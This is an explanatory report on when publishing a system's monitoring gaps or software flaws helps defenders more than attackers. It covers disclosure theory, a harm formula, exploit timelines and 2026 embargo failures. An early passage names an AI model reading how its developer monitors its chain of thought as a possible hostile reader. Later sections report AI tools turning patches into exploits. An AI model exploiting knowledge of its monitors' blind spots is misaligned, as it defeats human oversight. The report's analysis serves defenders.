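# Publishing a System's Monitoring Gaps: When It Helps Defenders More Than Attackers

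## What a monitoring gap is and how to weigh its two kinds of reader

A monitoring gap is behaviour of a system that its monitors do not record, recognise, or notice in time to act on. Every monitored system has gaps, because cameras, sensors, logs and guards cost money and cover only part of the system. The operator usually knows about a few of them and has to decide whether to tell anyone. Publishing them lets outsiders watch the unmonitored places and press for repairs, but it also shows people who mean harm where they can act unseen. People in computer security and the military have long given opposite answers to this question, and much of the theory of disclosure began as an attempt to explain how both could be right.

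For example, a multi-storey car park with twenty cameras and one guard could have three monitoring gaps. No camera covers the north stairwell, so nothing that happens there is recorded. A camera covers the ramp, but the software that alerts the guard responds only to moving cars, so a person lying on the ramp sets off no alarm. The roof camera films everything, but the guard doesn't look through its footage until each morning, hours after any break-in.

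Now suppose the operator publishes a plan of what the cameras cover. A tenant reads that nobody watches the north stairwell, starts glancing in as she passes, and one evening sees that a man has fallen on the steps and phones for help. She is a friendly detector, meaning an outside person or instrument that uses published information to find failures and report them. A thief reads the same plan and waits in the stairwell to steal a handbag. He is a hostile reader, meaning anyone who uses the same information to cause harm unseen. A monitored system can also be a hostile reader, since an AI model may come across a description of how its developer monitors it, for instance by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts).

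The man's fall is an accidental failure, a harmful fault that nobody intends and that publishing the gap does not change. Publishing the plan makes the steps neither more nor less slippery. Much of the writing on disclosure covers only attackers, and leaving out accidental failures matters a good deal once there are numbers to put in.

The thief might have found the stairwell without the plan, by looking up and seeing no camera. Finding a gap or flaw without having read about it is called independent discovery. He also has to do something before the plan is useful to him, such as giving up his usual street and learning when tenants come and go. The effort a hostile reader needs to change behaviour and use a gap is called the adaptation cost. It is close to nothing for the thief, but in other settings it can be years of work.

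### Kerckhoffs's principle and the limits of secrecy

The classic argument for openness comes from military cryptography. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who listed six requirements for a secure military cipher in 1883. One was, roughly, that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later wrote: "The enemy knows the system being used." A cipher consists of a method and a key. Many people have to share the method, and the enemy will eventually capture it or work it out, while the key is a short secret that the users can replace. Kerckhoffs's principle is that the cipher's security should depend entirely on the key.

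Kerckhoffs ruled out only relying on obscurity as the main protection. Hall and colleagues grant that the intuition behind secrecy is "in a technical sense correct". If a builder installs the best available protections and also keeps the design secret, attackers may well have more work to do, because they first have to find out how the system works. Hall and colleagues give two reasons against relying on secrecy. It is risky and creates a false sense of security, and over decades of experience closed designs have tended to be weaker, because opacity has side effects that undermine them. They add that the vulnerability lies in the flaw itself and exists whether or not anyone has described an attack on it. They also present transparency as a way of reasoning about what to disclose and to whom, with no duty to publish every detail.

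Under the principle, the car park's operator can't count the stairwell as safe just because the plan is in a locked drawer. Secrecy can still be an extra protection, but its value depends on the case, so the principle doesn't settle what the operator should do with the plan.

Some secrets also provide better extra protection than others. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, gives two reasons why keys are better secrets than methods. Users can have different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage from losing one, but they cannot easily vary the method. And if a machine picks the key at random, anyone can calculate how much effort guessing it will take, while nobody can predict how long an adversary will need to guess a method. A monitoring gap has both of the method's weaknesses. The unmonitored stairwell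 is in the same place for every visitor, and nobody can calculate how soon a thief will notice it.

The same post acknowledges that sometimes no better secret is available. A navy that must send a troopship across an ocean cannot encrypt the ship, so it has to rely on hiding the route. An operator with a gap it cannot close is in much the same position.

### Swire's two questions

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to reconcile the slogans "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships", which cannot both hold everywhere. Cybersecurity Wiki summarises his article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, under the same title. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them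 a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. Rating each effect as high or low gives four cells, and Swire named each after the setting where he thought it was typical.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open Source | Public Domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information Sharing | Military/Intelligence |

An army belongs at the bottom right. It knows who its own people are and can order them to improve the defences, and an enemy who reads its plans learns a great deal. Widely used software belongs at the top left because thousands of strangers run it, no channel reaches only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to install a repair. The abstract that Farber (2004) forwarded to a mailing list in *Interesting article on security and disclosure* gives the FBI and the CIA as an example of information sharing. Each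 agency could gain much from what the other knows, but so could their targets. The public domain covers information that is already so widely available that publishing it again hardly matters to either side.

Where a given gap falls in the table depends largely on what attackers would learn anyway. Swire worked on that question in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). His example is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser on the path but will not catch him twice, or catch his friends if he can warn them. Such a trick loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and pass on what they learn.

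Computer attackers can usually do all of that easily. Swire noted that the American military was then reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems. He also imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them trapped. An attacker with only one copy of the program would be foolish to try, but an attacker with many copies can lose eleven to the traps, find the safe way in, and tell everyone about it.

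A monitoring gap is what a system's monitoring does not see, like the part of a car park that a hidden camera misses. Swire concluded that openness suits firewalls and packaged software much better than it suits intrusion detection and wiretaps, at least if security is the only consideration. A burglar learns about a pit when he sees his accomplice fall into it, but he can walk past a hidden camera every night and learn nothing. Even if he gets away, he cannot tell whether he went unseen or whether a guard is reviewing the footage. Because he learns so little by trial and error, he would learn more from a published plan of the camera's coverage than from a published firewall design.

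The contrast is not absolute, because an operator that acts on what its monitors record already reveals part of its coverage, though slowly and unintentionally. Swire observed that if the defender posts a photograph from the hidden camera, attackers can work out the camera's location from the angle and background. Every arrest gives away similar information. In the First World War, British intelligence decrypted a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. To keep Berlin from suspecting that its codes were broken, the British made the text appear to have leaked from inside the Mexican government.

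Swire also described a case in which openness has no benefit. If defenders have patched every hole they can and one flaw remains, announcing it will show more attackers how to get in without suggesting an improvement to anyone.

The weak point of the scheme is the rating for attackers. Adam Shostack wrote in *Swire on Disclosure* that the paper was great, but objected that the amount an attacker learns from each attack is harder to estimate than Swire had allowed. Guessing too low is the dangerous error, because a defender may then leave a hole open in the belief that attackers will need weeks to figure something out. Shostack also considered whether attackers already know of a flaw before anyone publishes it. He described information about weaknesses as moving through public, restricted and underground markets, and said it is hard to know how good the underground market is. Swire agreed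 in the comments that the amount attackers learn from an attack is often hard to estimate, but kept surveillance as the one clear case where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret.

The error can also go the other way. Security experts Swire interviewed for his 2001 draft told him that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, and that many intruders followed a script and did not know what to do when a step failed. "High" and "low" are therefore guesses that an operator has no good way to check before publishing. That is a reason to ask instead how much hostile use would make publication do more harm than good.

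### What the two ratings are made of

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) broke Swire's two effects into factors that people can look up or at least argue about. They were writing about scientific research that criminals or hostile states might misuse, and wanted to know when publishing it prevents more misuse than it causes.

To assess how much a publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would know anyway. If independent discovery is easy and discoverers share what they find, publication adds little. They then consider whether attackers can apply the knowledge. Attackers have to find and understand the publication, and they may need money, equipment or skills that no publication supplies. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it themselves.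 Shevlane and Dafoe also list transferability, the ease of turning defensive knowledge into an attack. Their example is the design of a detection system, which can help someone avoid detection. A list of monitoring gaps is an extreme case because it needs no conversion.

On the defenders' side, they ask whether defenders already knew, how many more people will work on the problem after the disclosure, whether an effective fix exists, and what it takes to get the fix to everyone who needs it. Their comparisons depend heavily on the last two questions. A software patch often takes only weeks to write, fixes the flaw completely and reaches most machines over the internet. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and wrote that no simple, fully effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. Fixing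 the flaw meant changing the locks in each building.

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) studied the related problem of whether governments should reveal information that terrorists could use, such as the weaknesses of commercial nuclear plants. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise this line of work, the answer depended on how likely the terrorists were to have the information already and on how well the government could use openness to find and fix weaknesses. Two groups of researchers thus identified nearly the same factors.

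Shevlane and Dafoe used the case of GPT-2, a model that generates text, to warn against assuming that computer security's conclusions about disclosure apply to AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of the model for fear of mass-produced fake news and reviews. Both OpenAI and its critics used the language of computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and researchers who published similar models replied that malicious actors could build their own anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. Those replies are sound for software flaws because patches are quick, complete and easy to spread. Machine-written propaganda may or may not have a comparable fix, and Shevlane and Dafoe thought that openness probably had weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. GPT-2 is long obsolete and their paper is about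 research results, not monitoring, but their advice about method still holds. A conclusion about disclosure in one field applies to another only to the extent that the facts about discovery and repair are the same in both.

Researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that someone else would have published the same thing within months. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that argument and think each researcher should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

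Their framework deliberately covers only direct and intentional misuse. It leaves out unsafe defects and careless use, though an appendix suggests the analysis is relevant there too. An analysis of monitoring gaps has to drop that restriction, because accidents can go unnoticed in unmonitored areas even when there is no attacker.

### Why only asymmetries matter

Openness can speed up both attackers and defenders without giving either an advantage. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued this in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). He was disagreeing with both camps in the debate over open-source software, those who expected the code's many readers to find the bugs and those who expected the readers to be attackers.

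His argument starts from what engineers know about testing. Suppose a large program contains many bugs, and bug *i* turns up at its own rate E*ᵢ*, so its chance of surviving *t* hours of random testing is e^(−E*ᵢt*). Testers find the conspicuous bugs first and the obscure ones much later. Summed over many bugs, the program's failure rate after *t* hours is about K/*t*, where K stands for the quality of the original code. Reliability thus grows only in proportion to testing time, so a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of testing.

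Closing the system makes each bug λ times harder to find for both attackers and defenders. With the same bugs present, an attacker succeeds only 1/λ as often. But more bugs remain, because the defenders' *t* hours of testing are only as effective as *t*/λ hours were before. These effects cancel, so the failure rate is K divided by λ × (*t*/λ), which is still K/*t*. Opening the system reverses both effects, and they cancel again.

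Anderson's later *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* lists the result's assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent, testers find them at random, and repairs follow at once. He did not believe these assumptions held in practice. He used the theorem to direct attention to the cases where it fails, and he went through a long list of them, several of which apply to monitoring gaps.

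Vendors do not fix reported flaws at once. Anderson cited a study of IBM's mainframes in which the company fixed bugs on the eighth report, and described vendors that shipped a patch only when bad publicity forced them to. His team once gave a vendor a grace period before publication, and the vendor's departments spent all of it arguing about which of them was to blame. Flaws are also not always independent. For about twenty years, hardly anyone outside the payment industry looked at the processors that protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

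Scrutiny is also uneven. A component's soundness depends on the attention it actually gets, and volunteers seldom enjoy checking the dull parts of a system. Hall and colleagues cite the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who similarly argues that open code improves security only if people really study it and the developers fix bugs promptly.

The number of bugs alone can also favour the attacker. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would surface once in a billion hours. An attacker who can use any of them needs about a thousand hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours looking has about a one in a thousand chance of having removed the bug the attacker finds. Eric Rescorla, whose argument Anderson called disturbing, argued that if flaws are unrelated, finding and publishing them may do net harm, because each patch barely strengthens the patched machines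 while the unpatched ones become trivial to attack.

Publishing a monitoring gap will nearly always help both attackers and defenders, so showing that it helps one side doesn't settle whether to publish. The operator's decision depends on whether publication would increase hostile use by a larger factor than it would reduce the time attackers have to exploit the gap and defenders' inability to see them doing it.

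### A measure for comparing cases

A simple formula puts these considerations on one scale:

**expected harmful events = (h + f)(1 − d)T**

Here *h* is the yearly number of hostile uses of the gap, and *f* is the yearly number of accidental failures in it. *d* is the share of these events that somebody catches in time to prevent harm, so 1 − *d* is the share that does damage. *T* is the number of years the gap stays open. The formula is this report's own simplification and appears in none of the works above. It assumes that every event does equal harm, that the yearly rates stay constant while the gap is open, and that a closed gap causes no further harm.

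*T*, the time to repair, runs from the start of the comparison until the gap is closed wherever it matters. For a flaw in software on a million machines, *T* ends when the machines have the patch, which may be long after the vendor has written it. If nobody repairs the gap, *T* is the whole length of the comparison.

The factors from the previous sections affect *h*, *d* and *T*. Independent discovery raises *h* for a gap that the operator keeps secret. How far *h* rises after publication depends on the ability to apply the knowledge and the effort needed to adapt. Friendly detectors raise *d* if there are any and they look. *T* depends on whether a fix exists, how easily it spreads and how much pressure there is on whoever has to make it.

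This example follows the blind stairwell over three years, using invented numbers. While the plan is unpublished, the stairwell has two attempted thefts and ten accidents a year, and passers-by happen to notice a fifth of these events in time. After publication, attempted thefts rise to forty a year, while accidents stay at ten. Tenants who have read the plan now check the stairwell and catch half of all thefts and accidents. The only remaining variable is the repair.

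| Case | h | f | d | T (years) | Harmful events over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished, not repaired | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 12 × 0.8 × 3 = 28.8 |
| Published, repaired in three months | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 6.25 |
| Published, no repair possible | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 50 × 0.5 × 3 = 75 |

If a camera goes up on the stairwell within three months, publication removes more than three quarters of the harm, even though attempts rise twentyfold. Publication more than doubles the harm if no camera can ever go there. It breaks even if the repair takes 28.8 ÷ 25 = 1.15 years, or about fourteen months.

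For the gap that nobody can repair, the formula also gives the threshold that Shostack's objection required. Publication is worthwhile only if (*h* + 10) × 0.5 × 3 is less than 28.8, so *h* must stay below 9.2. The operator still cannot predict *h*, but it is easier to judge whether hostile use will stay under about nine attempts a year, starting from two, than to predict the exact number.

The benefit of publication comes entirely from fewer accidents. Of the 28.8 harmful events in the secret case, 24 are accidents and 4.8 are thefts. Publication with a quick repair cuts accidents to 1.25 but raises thefts slightly, to 5. If nobody ever slipped in the stairwell, even a three-month repair would not quite have justified publication. People who consider only attackers or only accidents can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same gap, and each be right about the events they considered.

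The assumption of equal harm matters for the same reason. If one theft does as much harm as *w* accidents, publication with the quick repair prevents more harm than it causes as long as *w* is below about 114. If no repair is possible, *w* must be below about a sixth. A car park easily meets the first condition, but a gap that lets someone steal a weapon may not. In that case, counting thefts and accidents equally will be misleading.

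Using a single value of *d* for both kinds of event also favors publication. A man who has slipped stays where he fell, but a thief who knows that tenants look in will wait until they have gone. If publication raises the share of accidents caught to a half but leaves the share of thefts caught at a fifth, the repaired case has 9.25 harmful events rather than 6.25, and the unrepairable one has 111 rather than 75. The ranking stays the same in this example, though the margin shrinks.

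Keeping a gap secret prevents little harm if attackers have already found it on their own. If thieves had discovered the stairwell without help and were already making twenty attempts a year, there would be 30 × 0.8 × 3 = 72 harmful events with the gap kept secret, almost as many as the 75 that would follow from publishing it with no prospect of repair.

The table leaves out the case where the operator says nothing but still installs the camera within three months. That would result in 12 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 2.4 harmful events, fewer than in any of the three cases in the table. Much of the argument for publication therefore rests on the suspicion that an operator free to stay silent will not make the repair, and Anderson's experience with vendors suggests that this suspicion is often justified.

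The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret at first but still puts pressure on the vendor to repair it. The finder tells the party that can repair the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed delay. During this delay, called the embargo, only those preparing the repair know of the flaw. If the vendor repairs it in time, the drawbacks are the same as those of a quiet repair. If not, the finder publishes while the gap is still open. Hall and colleagues contrast coordinated disclosure with full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone everything at once. They report that security researchers widely regard coordinated disclosure as the better practice, though its proper timetable remains in dispute.

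If no repair is in sight, delaying publication only postpones the problem, so the operator may want to limit who reads the disclosure or how much detail it contains. Restricted disclosure gives the details to vetted readers and a summary or nothing to the public. Redaction removes passages from a document before its release. Both keep *h* down, but they also reduce the number of friendly detectors and the public pressure. In the unrepairable stairwell, suppose that the operator shows the plan only to tenants, that attempts rise from two a year to five because some tenants talk, and that the tenants catch 40 per cent of all events. There would then be 15 × 0.6 × 3 = 27 harmful events, slightly fewer than the 28.8 under complete secrecy, though one more attempt a year would eliminate the difference.

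## Software flaws: faster repair against faster attack

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its makers never intended, such as handing over control of a web server. People have argued for decades about when to publish such flaws, and no other disclosure question has better data. Most published flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared public catalogue. Vendors date their patches, and security companies run honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to record attacks. Researchers can use these records to compare when a flaw became public, when its patch was released and when the first known attack occurred, across thousands of flaws.

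Software flaws differ from monitoring gaps in ways that limit what we can learn from these records. A flaw lets an attacker in, while a gap only hides what the attacker does once inside. An attacker who tries a flaw usually finds out whether it works, whereas Swire's burglar can't tell whether a hidden camera has recorded him. A vendor can copy a patch to a million machines for almost nothing, but an operator has to buy a camera for every unmonitored stairwell.

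Accidents also matter much less for software than for the car park, where they accounted for the whole benefit of publication. Ordinary visitors to a website almost never trigger a security flaw in a way that hurts anyone, so the accidental failures *f* in (*h* + *f*)(1 − *d*)*T* are close to zero. The case for publishing therefore depends on a shorter time to repair, or on attackers already knowing about the flaw.

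### From full disclosure to the 90-day deadline

In the 1990s, people who reported flaws privately often heard nothing back. Some turned to full disclosure and posted everything they knew to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where the vendor, its customers and any attackers could read it on the same day. This pushed vendors to act faster but left their customers exposed with no patch to install.

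Coordinated disclosure begins with a private report. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes the early steps for people who maintain code built on PHP, many of them in their spare time. PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The guide advises maintainers to answer the finder quickly, even when they have nothing to report, and to promise only what they can deliver. The maintainer and the finder then have to agree on a publication date themselves, because GitHub's private advisory page, where much of this work happens, has no field for an embargo.

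Next the maintainers confirm the flaw, then write and test a patch. If other organisations repackage the software, as Linux distributors do, the maintainers send them the patch under embargo so that every version is ready on the same day. On that day the public gets the patch and a notice. Finally, users install the patch, which often takes longer than all the other steps.

Disclosure deadlines put pressure on vendors who delay repairs. Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, popularised a limit of 90 days, after which the finder publishes whether or not a patch exists. The team allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2021, when a vendor patches in time, the team has generally waited 30 days after the patch before publishing technical details, so that users can install it first.

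Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the web-traffic company Cloudflare, thinks the assumptions behind the 90-day rule no longer hold. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he lists four: whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it, anyone else will be slow to find it, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack. Researchers had tested some of these assumptions long before AI changed the probabilities and times involved.

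### Studies of disclosure before AI

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang compared how quickly vendors patched public and undisclosed flaws. They used records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinated flaw reports, and the security site SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones, and vendors patched severe flaws more quickly.

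That result gives a rough test for full disclosure. If the daily chance of a patch is constant, multiplying it by two and a half cuts the expected wait to two fifths. Publishing a flaw before a patch exists then reduces the number of attacks during the wait only if attacks per day stay below two and a half times their earlier rate.

Attacks on a software flaw can increase sharply after the flaw is disclosed. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched Symantec's records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether those files had appeared before the flaws were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterward, the volume of attacks grew by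 as much as 100,000 times.

The 100,000 is the top of the range, and the increase starts from a very low base because a spy with a secret flaw uses it on only a few chosen targets to avoid losing it. The method also finds only attacks that left a recognisable file behind. But even a thousandth of that increase, a factor of 100, would be far above two and a half.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared how attacks spread through a population of targets after full disclosure and after limited disclosure. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and led attackers to reach more of the targets. The effect was stronger when defenders had many other flaws to deal with.

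The total volume of attacks did not change, though. Full disclosure moved them earlier in the flaw's life, when fewer machines have the patch and a larger share of attacks will work. Counting attacks alone can therefore miss the damage. The unchanged total also means that part of the huge increase Bilge and Dumitras found after publication would have come anyway, whenever the flaw became public.

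### How often two people find the same flaw

An embargo protects users only until an attacker finds the flaw independently. In 2017, two teams estimated how often flaws are found independently and got quite different answers.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (working attacks) for flaws that were mostly unknown to the vendors. The flaws stayed useful for 6.9 years on average. In a given year, outsiders discovered and revealed about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws are found by someone else within a year.

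Both figures probably miss some rediscovery. RAND could count an outside discovery only when it became public, so it missed any rival intelligence agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Duplicate reports come only from people who wanted to report, and reporting usually stops once a patch is out. The populations also differ, since exploit collectors have reason to prefer obscure flaws, while volunteers and bounty hunters all search the same popular browsers.

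These percentages decide whether Rescorla was right to doubt the value of finding flaws. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) he compared two histories. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw, the only cost is the public phase, when attackers go after machines without the patch. If an attacker finds it first, there is a secret phase and then a public phase as well. But perhaps no attacker ever finds it, and then there is no cost at all. With *p* as the chance that an attacker eventually would, finding and publishing the flaw pays only if

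***p* × (secret cost + public cost) > public cost**

At *p* = 0.057, the secret phase would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as the public one. The multiple falls to 5.7 at 0.15, 4 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.5. The 2017 rates are for one year, so the chance over a flaw's whole life should be higher, though not every second finder is an attacker. Rescorla also looked at whether the supply of flaws in several operating systems was shrinking as people found them, which would be another benefit of the search, but he saw little sign of it.

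AI has probably raised *p* a good deal. In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw in an online store that let customers complete purchases without paying. The company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. An employee who sorted the reports said that near-identical ones came in waves, within days of someone finding a flaw with an AI tool. Anand worried about how many others had found the flaw and kept quiet.

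Eleven reports of one flaw don't show how often separate people find the same flaw, because flaws that only one person reported rarely get a blog post. The pair of PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell is a more telling case. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* reports that the security firm Calif reported its finding on 11 August 2026, that OpenAI independently found the same underlying cause, and that the security company Wiz began its own investigation on 19 August and reported on 24 August. AI played a part in several of these investigations. The flaws affected PHP versions going back more than a decade, yet separate teams found them within about two weeks of each other. This may be partly because PHP's maintainers had noticed a related problem in 2024, which gave others something to look at.

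Attackers can search in the same way. Earlier in the year, Google identified what it called the first zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI help, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers start using before a patch exists. Google says its discovery may have prevented mass attacks. By Rescorla's reasoning, this flaw was worth finding because attackers had found it too.

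### Time to exploit and time to patch

The most quoted figure in this debate is the mean time to exploit, the average number of days between a flaw's disclosure, or its patch, and the first known attack. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, put it at 63 days for 2018–19 and five days for 2023. According to a reader's comment on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), Mandiant's *M-Trends* report of March 2026 put it at minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the disclosure or patch.

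The mean time from publication to first attack can be negative even when most attacks begin after publication. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws three days after publication, and spies start using a tenth 97 days before publication. The mean is (9 × 3 − 97) ÷ 10, or minus seven days.

Mixing early and late attacks also hides their opposite implications for publication. Publication may have caused the nine late attacks, but it cannot have caused the early one. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes another early case, in which Amazon's honeypots caught attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix's networking products before its disclosure. Earlier publication would have helped defenders there, since the attackers already had what they needed. A rise in attacks on undisclosed flaws therefore lowers the average and seems to support more secrecy, although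 it is closer to a reason to publish sooner.

The average also leaves out every flaw that nobody attacks. If an analyst computes it soon after the year ends, it misses slow attacks that have not happened yet, so attacks on that year's flaws look faster than they will once those attacks are counted.

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), gives some idea of how much the average omits. It covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but attackers used only 0.23 per cent of the year's flaws. Disclosure counts are a poor measure of danger. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* reports that automated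 numbering had added about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel alone, and that Google had seen no zero-day attacks using any of them.

Attacks did increase. GTIG counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days accounted for a modest part of the rise, going from an average of 8 a month to 11. Publication matters most for the rest, the n-days, which attackers first use after the vendor has published a fix. These more than doubled, from roughly 3 a month to nearly 7.

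The numbers are small enough for one vendor's release schedule to shift them, as GTIG's researchers warned in remarks quoted by ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026). Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, twice the year's average, but one month is too little data to tell whether that was noise. GTIG wrote that attackers were possibly finding it more efficient to have AI tools read patches and announcements than to hunt for new flaws, though it did not prove that AI caused the growth in n-days.

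Evidence for the suspicion has since grown. Anand used a language model to build a working attack from published patches for React, a popular web framework, in 30 minutes. This used to take skilled people days. In November 2026 GTIG described a server on which an attacker's software watched for security fixes, worked out attacks and launched them around the clock with nobody approving each step. *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, in Hindustan Times, reports this and also covers two flaws in a print-management system. Researchers had AI-built attacks working within a day of publication, and by the fourth day someone was attacking hundreds of organisations.

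Skilled groups used to build attacks first, and everyone else waited for them to publish working code. DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı* argues that AI has ended this dependence for many attackers. By making published information easier to adapt, AI has enlarged the group that Shevlane and Dafoe expected to gain most from publication.

Organisations often repair flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them. In its 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon estimated that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of their instances of flaws that the American government lists as exploited, while the median time until mass attacks on such flaws appeared was five days. The 2025 edition reported that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws it examined in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls,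 during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. These flaws were known to be under attack and had official warnings, so the figures for ordinary flaws are likely to be worse.

The PHP case provides a newer figure: a month after the patch, more than half of over 50 million exposed servers still lacked it, according to data from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP security Groundhog Day* (2026). The figure is somewhat uncertain, since Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives estimates of between two and more than five million exposed machines. Scanners also often rely on version numbers, which can mislead in both directions. For example, some distributors repair an old version without changing its number. Still, no plausible correction would reduce the patching time from a month to the hours that attackers now need.

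### The embargoes that failed in 2026

Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, found a flaw in the Linux kernel in the spring of 2026 and agreed with the Linux distributors on an embargo of only five days. The embargo lasted a few hours because other people had independently found the same class of flaw, which Kim called Dirty Frag, and published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and within 24 hours Microsoft confirmed that attackers were using the flaw.

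This can happen without anyone breaking a promise. The publishers had done their own work and had no obligation to Kim's group, so stricter rules for its members would not have helped. A week earlier, another team had published a different Linux kernel flaw, found in a one-hour AI scan. That may have drawn others to the kernel, as happened with Anderson's cash machine processors.

A rumour of a flaw can also be enough to find it. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that his own AI agents could find a flaw from only a rough description, before any public patch existed. Schneier repeated this account in September, along with a comment by the programmer Simon Willison that such speed looks incompatible with the way open-source projects run embargoes. Madhavapeddy is an expert who knew which hint to take seriously, and one success doesn't show how often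 the method fails. But if his experience is common, any detail that distinguishes one reported flaw from another during an embargo gives attackers a head start. That would include the name of the affected product, which Project Zero publishes about a week after reporting a flaw under a policy it began to try in 2025.

The PHP2Shell leak allows a partial check because several companies recorded it hour by hour. The table combines Amazon's observations with the PHP Foundation's account, as given in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and Fastly's *PHP2Shell*.

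| Time in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th | An Amazon honeypot records one attempt to use the flaws |
| 20th, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread online without technical details |
| 20th, 19:30 | PHP announces the patch for the next day, a day earlier than planned |
| 20th, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its demonstration by mistake |
| 21st, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several further attempts |
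| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases images containing the fix |
| 21st, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch to everyone |

Fastly, which filters traffic for websites, saw no tools named after the flaws for about 13 hours after the CVE numbers leaked. The first appeared eight hours after the demonstration video. The leak alone seems to have prompted much less activity than the video did, at least among people who named their tools after the flaws. Fastly's count would miss attackers who didn't, and Amazon saw attempts two hours before Fastly did.

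The attempt on 17 October is harder to explain, because none of the known leaks is early enough to account for it. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes the post by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in which it remained "unclear how the actor acquired exploit information prior to disclosure". The attempt came from an address belonging to a commercial anonymity service, which AWS took as a sign of a hostile actor. The information could have come from an unknown leak or another independent discovery, and the two call for opposite remedies. AWS also could not say whether the early attempts would have worked against a real website.

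The ordinary leak began with a misunderstanding. A self-employed consultant posted the CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News to warn people that an important update was coming. He later apologised, saying he hadn't known of an embargo and that his contact, and her contact before her, had believed there was none. By the time he posted, the information had passed through so many people that the embargo was no longer mentioned. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* adds that other people were already spreading the news.

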